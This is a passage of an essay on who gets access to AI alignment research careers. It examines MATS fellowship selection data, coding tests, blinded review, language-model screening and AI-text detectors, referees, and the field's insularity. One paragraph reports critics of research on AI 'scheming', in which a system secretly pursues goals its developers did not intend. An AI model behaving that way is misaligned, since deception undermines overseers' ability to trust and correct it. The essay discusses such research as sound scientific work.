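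The mechanism is plausible. In a closely connected group, everyone hears about an unlucky early result at once and may drop a good idea together. With fewer connections, someone is more likely to keep testing it. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found this effect in computer simulations. Sparsely connected groups reached the truth more reliably but more slowly. Later simulations by other philosophers suggested that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, the group is small and evidence is scarce. Alignment research arguably fits that description, but the simulations leave out researchers' need for references, salaries and visas.

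Living far away may not provide much independence. Wanjiku would read the same forums as people in Berkeley and apply to the same funders, so she would meet the fashionable ideas anyway. She would miss the conversations in which someone explains why an idea failed or admits to doubts that never appeared in a paper. The researcher in Southeast Asia soon withdrew most of the claim and concluded that they could not do their best work alone.

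Occasional contact might preserve some independence and cost much less than relocation. Mentors could travel instead of Wanjiku, since Kenya replaced visas for foreign visitors with an online travel authorization in 2024 and a mentor from Berkeley can get to Nairobi far more easily than she can get to Berkeley. A program could send two mentors there for two weeks to work with a dozen researchers, then continue with weekly calls. If it chose the dozen at random from a larger group of suitable applicants and gave the rest only the calls, it could also measure how much the time in person helped.

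## How fellowships choose among applicants

Candidates who have the training, the money and the right to travel still need a program to choose them. MATS (2026) appears to be the most detailed analysis of how an alignment fellowship chooses its fellows. It covers five cohorts, from 6.0 to 10.0 (summer 2026).

The analysis is unsigned, dated May 10, 2026, and not on MATS's own website. Its author probably had a lot of help from an AI system, since notes about software bugs appear among the findings and several written conclusions contradict the tables beside them. MATS's official pages confirm the outline. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS describes a general application, central evaluations and then a review by mentors. It also tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, which fits the 5.7% in the analysis. But these pages don't give the detailed figures, so outsiders can't easily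 check them.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda. According to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the streams reviewed their own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. MATS added some central review in 9.0 and made the process fully central in 10.0.

Applicants to MATS cohort 10.0 first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then graded the rest against written rubrics, and most who advanced did so because of a high score. Those who advanced applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applicants at each stage.

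| Stage | Applicants left | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, an interview or other serious attention | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

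Nearly two-thirds of the applicants (1,399) were eliminated before any stream reviewed them. Staff chose the tracks, rubrics and weights, but a language model apparently did the grading at the stage that eliminated the most applicants.

Elsewhere in the analysis, the number of people who reached the mentors is given as about 600, not 804. Special routes may account for much of the difference. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 14 people who advanced because of excellent coding-test results and 133 whom MATS added because a language model recommended them for a particular stream.

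### What the score rewards

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. Their score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS graded technical execution as a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). It also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it came from a neighboring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

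MATS chose these weights by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would have best predicted which applicants the mentors ranked. The last column of this table is an inference about how earlier opportunities could raise each grade.

| Input | Weight in the score | Weight that best fits the mentors' choices | What can raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
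| Research skills | 0.500 | 0.571 | Months of unpaid projects, a willing supervisor, a university with an AI group |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 | A relevant job or degree, money for computing |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 | Programming from an early age, a job at a technology company |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 | Good schools, a technical degree |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 | Practice at writing about oneself and one's work |

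All five grades measure applicants' skills when they apply. Suppose the 27-year-old engineer gets 1 for research, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills, on a scale from 0 to 4. Her technical execution score is 2.6 and her overall score is 1.86, close to the average of 1.78 among the empirical applicants whom MATS rejected before mentor review. If a mentored project raises her research grade to 3, her overall score becomes 2.86, well above the 2.46 average of those who reached mentor review. Raising her mathematics grade from 2 to 4 would add only 0.14 to her overall score.

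One point in research counts as much as about seven points in mathematics, and research experience is what people with little free time find hardest to get. MATS has a good reason to value research experience, since fellows have only a few months to complete a project. But an equally able applicant who could not afford to do an unpaid project will usually get a lower score.

The adjustment for relevance matters most to people who change fields. If a physicist earns a perfect research grade of 4 for work in a distant field, the adjustment reduces it to 2.4, which lowers the overall score by 0.8. A student whose university had an AI safety group could have picked a relevant project from the start.

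The mentors' choices suggest that MATS gave mathematics too little weight and machine learning engineering too much. The evidence is thin because mentors ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants in the calculation, and better weights would have improved the predictions only slightly. A formula that copies the mentors' preferences will also copy any unfairness in them. Giving more weight to mathematics might help a physicist but would do little for Carl, whose school didn't teach calculus.

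People who can keep applying also do better. About a quarter of applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied to MATS before, and streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Returning applicants averaged 1.93 on the score and newcomers 1.51. Some may have improved or learned how to write the application. Others probably came back because they had nearly succeeded the first time, so these figures may overstate how much applying again helps a typical rejected applicant.

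Among empirical applicants who reached the final stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. These figures come from a table in the written summary, but they conflict with its text, which says that mentors saw little difference between the two groups at that stage. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization also had a better chance.

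### Gender and degrees

Women made up 24% of applicants who reported their gender in cohort 7.0 and 31% in cohort 10.0. The table shows how many men and women passed the mentors' bar, which in cohort 10.0 meant getting an offer or a place on the waiting list. The counts come from MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
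|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 8.2% (31 of 377) | 11.1% (14 of 126) |
| 8.0 | 27% | 7.0% (42 of 597) | 5.3% (12 of 228) |
| 9.0 | 29% | 9.3% (45 of 484) | 10.2% (21 of 205) |
| 10.0 | 31% | 8.3% (76 of 918) | 7.0% (30 of 430) |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in two. In cohort 10.0 the 95% intervals were 6.7–10.2% for men and 4.9–9.8% for women, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, too few to support any conclusion.

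Similar pass rates make a large bias against women at this stage less likely, but they don't rule one out. If women tend to apply only when they have unusually strong records, equal rates would mean reviewers judged them more harshly. Comparing men and women with the same scores would help settle this. The gender table also leaves out almost 40% of the applicants to cohort 10.0, most of whom presumably did not answer the question. The racial groups are too small, and too many answers are missing, to compare pass rates by race.

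The figures on degrees are less reliable. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28% in cohort 9.0 to 8% in cohort 10.0. But the degree shares for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%. If everyone in the missing quarter had a doctorate, the share would have risen to 33%.

The earlier cohorts don't have this problem. Between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. The written summary describes the opposite trend. If the table is right, applicants without a research degree had to compete with more people who had one.

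### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, many MATS applicants took a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with admission decisions and with mentors' later evaluations of fellows.

The analysis uses the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the test predicted admission. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so a useless test gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

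| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor evaluations | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate them higher than other fellows. Averaged over all 198 fellows, the correlation between scores and mentor ratings is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

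Practice raises scores on coding tests, and practice takes free time. If the scores don't predict research performance, MATS was rejecting some people for not having practiced, without selecting better researchers. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS has not dropped coding tests entirely. Empirical applicants for winter 2027 could face one lasting three to five hours. It may be a better test, because MATS had already replaced the standard test with a custom version for cohort 10.0.

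Dropping coding tests could also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. A test gives people without an elite degree a way to show their ability, and without one reviewers would probably rely more on publications. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, an applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they published after the program. Reviewers who prefer published applicants may therefore be right about who will publish next, but they would still pass over people who never had the chance to write a first paper.

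The 14 people who advanced to the mentors because of their coding results provide limited evidence on this. Streams ranked five of them, or 36%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. According to the analysis, this is clear added value because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular applicants. But those low scorers averaged 0.06 out of 4, which suggests that their applications were incomplete or that MATS failed to grade them properly. With so few people, the true rate for the strong coders could be anywhere from 16% to 61%, so they may have been no better than the average finalist.

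### Only admitted people get evaluated

Mentors can evaluate only the fellows MATS admits, which makes it hard to tell whether a test works. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. A relationship that is strong among all applicants can look weak among the few admitted, because they are fairly similar.

Suppose that applicants score 1, 2 or 3 for coding and 1, 2 or 3 for research judgment, with all nine combinations equally common, and that a fellow's performance is the sum of the two scores. Among all applicants, the correlation between coding and performance is 0.71. If the program admits only people whose sum is at least 5, its fellows are strong coders with average judgment, average coders with strong judgment, and people who are strong at both. Among these fellows, the correlation is only 0.50.

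If the people who are strong at both take jobs instead, every remaining fellow has a sum of exactly 5. Weak coders got in only because they were stronger in the other area, so all the fellows perform equally well. Their coding scores therefore don't predict their performance, even though coding still accounts for half of it.

This effect could partly explain CodeSignal's poor results. It also affects MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which compares the overall score with a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for their shared stream. The correlation was 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed the earlier stages, so most of the weak candidates were missing.

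Even within the admissions process, MATS's composite score looks less useful when the pool narrows. *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score predicted which applicants the streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because applicants whom the score kept out could not be ranked, so the lower one is a fairer measure of how far the mentors agreed with the score.

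A program could find out how well its tests work by admitting a few people it would normally reject. If MATS gave ten places in each cohort to people chosen at random from just below the cutoff, it could compare their evaluations with those of fellows just above it. Each place would require a stipend, housing and a mentor's time, and some of the ten might struggle. But after three cohorts, MATS would have evaluations of 30 such fellows, which it could use to judge whether the cutoff was in the right place.

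### How little of fellows' performance applications predict

Coding results were only one part of the application. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines several features, including education, experience and, in later cohorts, scores from human reviewers. Together they accounted for 8% of the variation in mentor evaluations in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. The text beside the table gives the share as always below 25%, which conflicts with the figures for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

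Even these figures are probably too high, because a statistical model with many features and few people will fit some of the random noise in the data. The analysis apparently used five features for the 57 fellows in cohort 7.0 and nine for each of the two later cohorts, which had 67 and 55 fellows. Random numbers in place of those features would on average have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The standard correction for this lowers the three shares to roughly 0%, 24% and 12%.

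Range restriction is one reason the shares are low. Another is that fellows' results depend on things nobody knows when they apply, such as whether the project is feasible and how well they will get along with their mentor. Mentor evaluations are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission separately, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, according to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. A mentor who likes a fellow's work seems to rate them more highly on all four.

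The analysis concludes that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork". If so, MATS would lose little by drawing lots among applicants with nearly equal scores, or by preferring those who reached their scores with less help and are therefore probably more able. To judge who had less help, MATS would have to ask applicants about their circumstances and trust the answers.

Some newer tests may depend less on an applicant's record. In cohort 10.0, many empirical streams used a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants in the top category and 12% of those whose results were below expectations. The results had almost no correlation with the overall score (0.03), so the test could identify people with good judgment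 and a limited record. It probably still favors people who have spent time around researchers, and no mentor evaluations were available to show whether it predicts performance.

### Whether reviewers favor famous institutions

The MATS figures don't show whether reviewers prefer applicants from prestigious universities. Better evidence comes from science funders and conferences that have blinded their reviews by hiding applicants' identities.

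The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation gives awards to young professors in chemistry and the life sciences. Starting with the 2021 awards, it told applicants to leave their name, gender and institution out of the technical proposal in their first submission. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compared the four award years before the change with the four after it. Applicants from the ten most prestigious institutions were 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to reach the next round before the change, and 1.2 times as likely after it. For applicants from unranked institutions, the figure rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

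The foundation also received fewer applications after the change, and invited 42% of applicants to the next round instead of 30%. Inviting a larger share reduces ratios like these even if reviewers judge applicants the same way. A rough check suggests that blinding still had an effect. The ratios imply that the share invited rose from about 47% to 51% for the top ten institutions and from about 21% to 37% for those outside the list. The odds ratio favoring the top institutions, which is less sensitive to the overall invitation rate, fell from about 3.4 to 1.7.

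Hultgren and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers changed from year to year and that nobody judged the same proposal both with and without names. They say bias explains the advantage that applicants from famous institutions lost under blind review. But affiliation with a famous institution might also indicate a stronger scientist, in which case blind reviewers would lack useful information.

In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) tested whether seeing authors' names affects reviewers' scores, using a randomized experiment at Cosyne, a conference on computational neuroscience. Four reviewers scored each of 657 submissions, and only two of them knew the authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names scored students' papers almost a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other papers. Among blind reviewers, this gap was more than 60% smaller, and the gap between authors at top-20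 institutions and everyone else was about 30% smaller.

Uchida collected the papers' citations and publication records five years later. Papers that blind reviewers would have accepted did about as well as those that reviewers who saw names would have accepted, and the data rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Famous authors may attract more citations for work of the same quality. That would make the choices of the reviewers who saw names look better than they were, which strengthens the case for blinding.

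In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how well papers would do. Reviewers somewhat underrated students' papers and expected students to give worse talks, but neither belief explained the preference for highly ranked institutions. Some reviewers may simply like those institutions. If the same is true in alignment fellowships, applicants from unknown universities would lose places for reasons unrelated to their likely performance.

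Reviewers can judge a two-page summary of a neuroscience study on its own, but much of a fellowship application describes the applicant's past. Even if the applicant's university is hidden, reviewers may guess it from a supervisor's name or a published paper, and removing those details would also remove evidence of skill. Blinding should therefore work best for written answers and work tests.

MATS is also more selective than Cosyne. It made offers to 5.7% of applicants, while Cosyne accepted about 60% of submissions. At Cosyne's actual cutoff, blinding had no statistically significant effect on the share of accepted papers from top institutions, but it did when Uchida simulated a stricter cutoff. Prestige may therefore matter more in a program as selective as MATS, though nobody has tested this.

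A program could grade the work blind and look at the résumé afterward. Hultgren and colleagues cite a study of such a process, in which reviewers were more likely to raise their scores after the blind stage for experienced applicants from well-resourced institutions. Blind grading would help an applicant from an unknown university only if the program kept the original grade when it made the final decision.

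Neither study found that blinding significantly affected gender gaps. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and in one, reviewers who knew the applicants' identities were less biased than those who didn't. Blinding is therefore not a reliable way for a program to increase its number of female fellows.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also be biased toward prestige, since they learn from text written by people who value it. In 2025, researchers began testing this by giving models the same paper under different authors' names. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes found in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* that a model could tell better economics papers from worse ones but favored prestigious institutions, famous economists and men. Howell and colleagues found in *Prestige over merit* that models were more likely to reject a paper when its authors appeared to come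 from a less prestigious institution.

Both teams studied reviews of academic papers, and models have changed since then. MATS's rubrics specify particular kinds of evidence, which may leave less room for general impressions, but a résumé gives a model more information than the affiliations listed on a paper. MATS describes its review for cohort 10.0 as partially blinded but doesn't explain in the demographic analysis what it hid or from whom.

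A language model is much easier to test for bias toward famous universities than a person is. MATS could copy a few hundred applications, replace the university in each copy with one that is more famous or less famous, and have the model grade both versions. A human reviewer might remember the first version when grading the second, but the model can grade each without access to the other. If the grades differed, MATS could use software to remove university names before grading, although a course or supervisor might still identify the university.

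A model that treats applicants fairly could still predict research potential poorly. For *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, MATS had a model classify the experience on older applicants' résumés as familiar, applied or expert. The number of items at each level explained only about 5% to 6% of the variation in mentor evaluations, compared with 16% to 18% for human reviewers' scores. MATS did not run cohort 10.0's complete scoring system on the older applications, so the comparison is not a fair test of that system. The result is still a reason to check the system against mentor evaluations before relying on it to reject most applicants.

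MATS also uses software to look for answers written by a language model, which its rules forbid. In cohort 10.0, the detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants (37%) it checked. On the question with the most answers, streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants it flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers it classified as human, according to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. The flagged answers may have been worse, or reviewers may have penalized them for looking artificial.

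According to the analysis, the detector can wrongly flag non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct their own writing. They might lose a place for trying to sound as fluent as other applicants. An applicant who has a friend in the field can ask them to fix the same sentences, and a detector is unlikely to flag the result.

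## References and personal contacts

A friend in the field can correct an applicant's sentences, but can also help her find research work and get a reference. Suppose the 27-year-old engineer shares a flat with someone who works at an alignment nonprofit. The flatmate tells her about a deadline, explains why a project like hers failed last year, and introduces her to a colleague who needs a programmer for a paper. After she has worked on the paper in the evenings for three months, the colleague can write her a reference. Without the flatmate, she would have to find the listing herself, post her idea on a forum and hope somebody answers, and compete for a place at SPAR to get a mentor.

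Personal contacts also save selectors work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. When a stranger applies, he thinks, "now I have to vet you". A reference from someone he trusts leaves him less vetting to do.

Some contacts come from luck, like a flatmate or a college friend, and others from work, like a mentor who has watched someone do research for months. Even contacts from work depend partly on privilege, because the research is often unpaid. Contacts are also very unevenly spread. In a 2019 survey, effective altruists reported how many people in the movement they could turn to for help. The most common answer was none, but 61% of the most engaged respondents had more than ten.

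### How applicants hear about openings

In a forum comment around the end of 2024, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, ranked personal recommendations as the program's largest source of applicants. Posts on X came next, followed by the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. Kidd was disputing a claim that effective altruism clubs at universities supplied most newcomers. He said only about a fifth of recent fellows had been undergraduates, and about half of those MATS accepted were working professionals.

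Kidd ranked the sources without giving percentages, so recommendations could account for half of the applicants or a fifth. He also didn't say how many people from each source got in. MATS does not appear to have published a newer ranking, and the mix has probably changed. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Around the start of 2026, MATS was also advertising its summer program to people who know nobody in the field by sponsoring a podcast, as the host mentions in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

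Different groups rely on different channels. In the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey, 22% of non-White respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of White respondents. Non-White respondents were also twice as likely to say that its online courses had helped them get involved. About 25% of women had heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with about 15% of men. If alignment programs show the same pattern, moving from word of mouth to public advertising might bring in more non-White applicants but miss some women.

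### What a trusted referee is worth

Each applicant to MATS cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts the referees by where they work, using labels from an AI system. Streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization (49 of 250), compared with 7.2% of everyone else. An applicant with two referees can count in two categories.

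| Where the referee works | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
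| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The engineer's manager at an ordinary software company belongs in the last row. The low rate there is probably due more to the applicants' lack of research experience than to any dislike of their referees.

The same caution applies to the first row. Replacing the manager with a researcher at an AI safety organization would not make the engineer's chances nearly three times as high if the rest of her application stayed the same. People usually get such a referee by doing research with them, which also gives them skills and a finished project. The type of referee was not a direct input to the scores that decided who reached the mentors, so any lead that applicants with these referees had by then came mostly from something else.

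The comparison group also exaggerates the gap because it includes 412 people who named no referee at all. Many of them left the process early, and streams ranked only three of the 412. Excluding them raises the rate for applicants without an AI safety referee from 7.2% to 8.9%.

Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, having an AI safety referee only weakly predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.568. For a yes-or-no feature, this AUC means that the share with an AI safety referee was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants than among the rest. All the information about referees together gave an AUC of 0.629, below the 0.68 for the application score at the same stage.

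Some of this remaining difference may also reflect stronger research records, and some may come from mentors' trust in people they know. To separate the two, MATS could hide references from a random half of mentors until they have made a first ranking.

Applicants can succeed without a referee at an AI safety organization. Of the 189 people whom streams ranked, 140 (74%) had none, though some may have known people in the field whom they did not name.

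### Do selectors overvalue familiar referees?

Economists use an outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination, to check whether selectors give a signal too much weight. If selectors favor people with the signal, they admit some with weaker prospects. Those people should then perform worse, on average, than admitted people without the signal.

Suppose mentors want fellows who will perform at 7 out of 10 or better, but add a point for applicants whose referee they know. They will then accept those applicants at 6 or better. If applicants in both groups range evenly from 5 to 9, the fellows whose referee the mentors know will average 7.5 and the others 8, so the favoritism can be detected from the half-point gap.

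No mentor evaluations existed yet for cohort 10.0, so MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses 86 fellows from cohort 9.0. The largest groups, and one small one, had these average ratings:

| Where the referee works | Fellows with such a referee | Average rating, with | Average rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |
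| AI or machine learning industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| University, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |

Fellows with an AI safety referee did slightly better than the others, so there is no sign that MATS overvalued these referees. Fellows with an academic machine learning referee did worse, which is consistent with selectors overvaluing professors in the subject. That would matter for access, because someone like Ruth, who joined a professor's research group as a student, can get such a referee much more easily than someone whose university had no such group.

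Both results could easily be due to chance. The analysis doesn't report how much individual ratings varied. With groups of this size, the gap of 0.49 for academic referees would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the ratings was below about 1.2 points. For the AI safety referees, it would have to be below about 0.8. MATS also compared seven types of referee, and with that many comparisons, one or two sizable gaps can appear by chance.

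The ratings could also hide favoritism. Mentors rate four things, including knowledge of AI safety, and a fellow who has already worked at an AI safety organization will usually know more about it. A mentor may also think better of someone a colleague recommended. Either way, the fellow could get a higher rating for the same research.

Averages can mislead even when the ratings are fair. In the example above, suppose applicants with a familiar referee are stronger as a group and range from 6 to 10. Those who get in will average 8, the same as the other fellows, although mentors still give them an unearned point. A better test would compare only the people who barely got in, but with 86 fellows there would be too few of them.

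MATS warns against reading much into this analysis, yet recommends making an AI safety referee more visible to mentors in the final stage, which seems premature. Among 59 fellows with the necessary data, the central reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor ratings, and adding the type of referee left the figure unchanged. The reviewers may already have accounted for whatever such a referee indicates. If so, highlighting it again would count the same evidence twice and disadvantage equally good applicants who have no contacts in the field.

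### The communities behind the network

Many of the field's personal ties go back to two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists, who gather around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, try to reason more accurately. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently, so the people who took it seriously worked largely with one another and turned to donors who shared their concern. Donors close to effective altruism still fund many training programs, including MATS and ARENA.

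No survey appears to cover the social background of technical alignment researchers. The effective altruism survey is the closest substitute, though most of its 2,078 respondents are not alignment researchers and nobody knows how well they represent the movement.

Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* reports that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the UK, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of the world's people live. In the UK, 41% of members were highly engaged, the largest share anywhere, compared with 25% outside Europe and the United States. Wanjiku, in Nairobi, is therefore less likely than a Londoner to meet a member, and the members she does meet are less likely to work in the movement or know many people who do.

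Three-quarters of the 2024 respondents were White, and 69% were men. Of those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. LessWrong's users look similar. Of the 558 who answered its 2023 survey, half lived in the United States, 79% were non-Hispanic White, and four people were Black. About a third had a master's degree or a doctorate.

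There are no recent figures on income. The effective altruism survey last asked about it in 2020, and respondents' incomes were lower than the survey team had expected, probably because so many were students or had just started work. A student's income is a poor guide to her family's. The 2020 survey also found little financial or job instability in respondents' childhoods. A member of the team has since written that effective altruists seem to come from "strikingly high" socioeconomic backgrounds, but recommends a better measure than the one the survey used.

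A reader had asked the team to collect such data because effective altruists often advise one another to take risks with their careers, and that advice may assume savings that a newcomer doesn't have. If so, even a generous contact could give the engineer bad advice, such as telling her to resign and apply full-time when her savings would last only four months.

The fellowships may be more international than these communities. MATS says about half of its fellows are "international", which may mean they come from outside the United States. That would include Canadians and Germans as well as Kenyans, so the figure doesn't show how many fellows come from poorer countries.

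### The criticism of insularity

The funders, researchers and employers in the field often know one another socially. They live in the same few cities, and some share houses or date each other. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that people in such a small community can mistake groupthink for truth and that a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities.

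Mechanistic interpretability is one example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. These critics have their own research to promote, but readers can easily check the second complaint against older papers.

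Transformer also quotes researchers who study claims of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They point out that most of the papers making these claims were written by a small, overlapping set of authors from a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They compare this to ape language research 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language in apes read too much into the animals' signs.

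Insularity affects entry more directly at the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read it, but becoming a member requires earning considerable trust from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment research is not enough. A machine learning professor who has never used LessWrong therefore starts as an outsider there, even though her record would easily impress a university.

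Defenders of close networks reply that trust and shared background save time the field cannot spare. Two people who have read the same 50 posts can skip the background and start with the open problem, and one can tell the other about a failed experiment without worrying that the information will be misused. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Forum discussions are quicker and often more careful than academic peer review, where overworked reviewers sometimes have a chatbot do the review.

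This is a good argument for letting people who already work together share drafts informally, but a weaker one for hiring mainly through acquaintances. A three-person team that receives 100 applications and needs two hours to review each one will spend 200 hours, or five full weeks of one person's time, so its founders have good reason to ask friends for names. MATS already has a system for judging more than 2,000 strangers, so it gains much less from relying on familiarity. Small teams could use a fellowship's evaluations by asking for the names of its strongest rejected applicants, if those applicants had agreed to share their results.

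### Ways in for people without contacts

An open application lets a stranger compete. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that most people finished the first stage in one to two hours, but later stages take far longer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports spending 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams, in about 4,500 words. With eight free hours a week, the engineer would need about three weeks to do the same.

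The writer got one of their top choices but regretted applying to so many streams and recommends applying to three to five. MATS had given similar advice, which the writer at first thought was silly. At the same pace per stream, following this advice would take roughly 7 to 14 hours. A friend who had been through the program could have told the writer to trust the advice, and strangers can now learn the same thing from posts like this one.

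An open application also can't help much if the real requirements are hard to meet. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who has donated to MATS, says in the introduction to the interview with Kidd that fellows vary in age and formal credentials, but that in practice applicants need some tangible research output. Contacts help people produce that output well before they apply.

A public work test could give applicants without contacts in the field a way to show their ability that doesn't depend on a referee. Each program now sets its own tests, and applicants usually have to pass an earlier stage to take them. If six programs each set a four-hour test, someone who applies to all six spends 24 hours on tests. She would spend four if the programs accepted one shared result. People could also take the shared test before deciding whether to apply, and a good result might encourage someone who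 had assumed the field was not for them.

A shared test would have serious weaknesses. Questions would leak, and people with more free time would practice more. Applicants could have an AI system answer for them unless someone supervised the test, which costs money. One poor result would count against an applicant at every program that used the test, whereas separate tests give applicants several chances. A program that adopted a shared test would also have to check it against mentor evaluations, as MATS did with CodeSignal.

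Hackathons take less time than most other routes. Apart Research, one of the organizations in the LinkedIn dataset, runs weekend events that people can join online. Teams build something small, write it up and submit it to judges. In perhaps 20 hours, a newcomer can produce public code, meet a few teammates and get comments from someone in the field. A round at SPAR takes 65 to 260 hours. Apart has also invited promising teams to continue their projects in a longer fellowship. But two days is too short to show whether a person can stick with a research problem, and parents or people who work weekends may not be able to take part.

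Open-source projects spread the work over a longer period. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, lets anyone join its discussions and contribute to some of its projects. Someone who regularly fixes bugs in a tool that researchers use can become known to them without an introduction, whether she lives in Nairobi or Berkeley. But it may take months before anyone knows her work well enough to write a reference, and she works unpaid in the meantime.

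Nobody appears to have measured whether hackathon participants or open-source volunteers are more likely to reach paid alignment work than similar people who took neither route. Hackathon winners' careers don't show this, because the winners might have found such work anyway. Apart could learn more by offering a mentor to a random half of the teams just below its prize winners and comparing how many people from each half were doing research a year later.

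## Does unequal access weaken alignment research?

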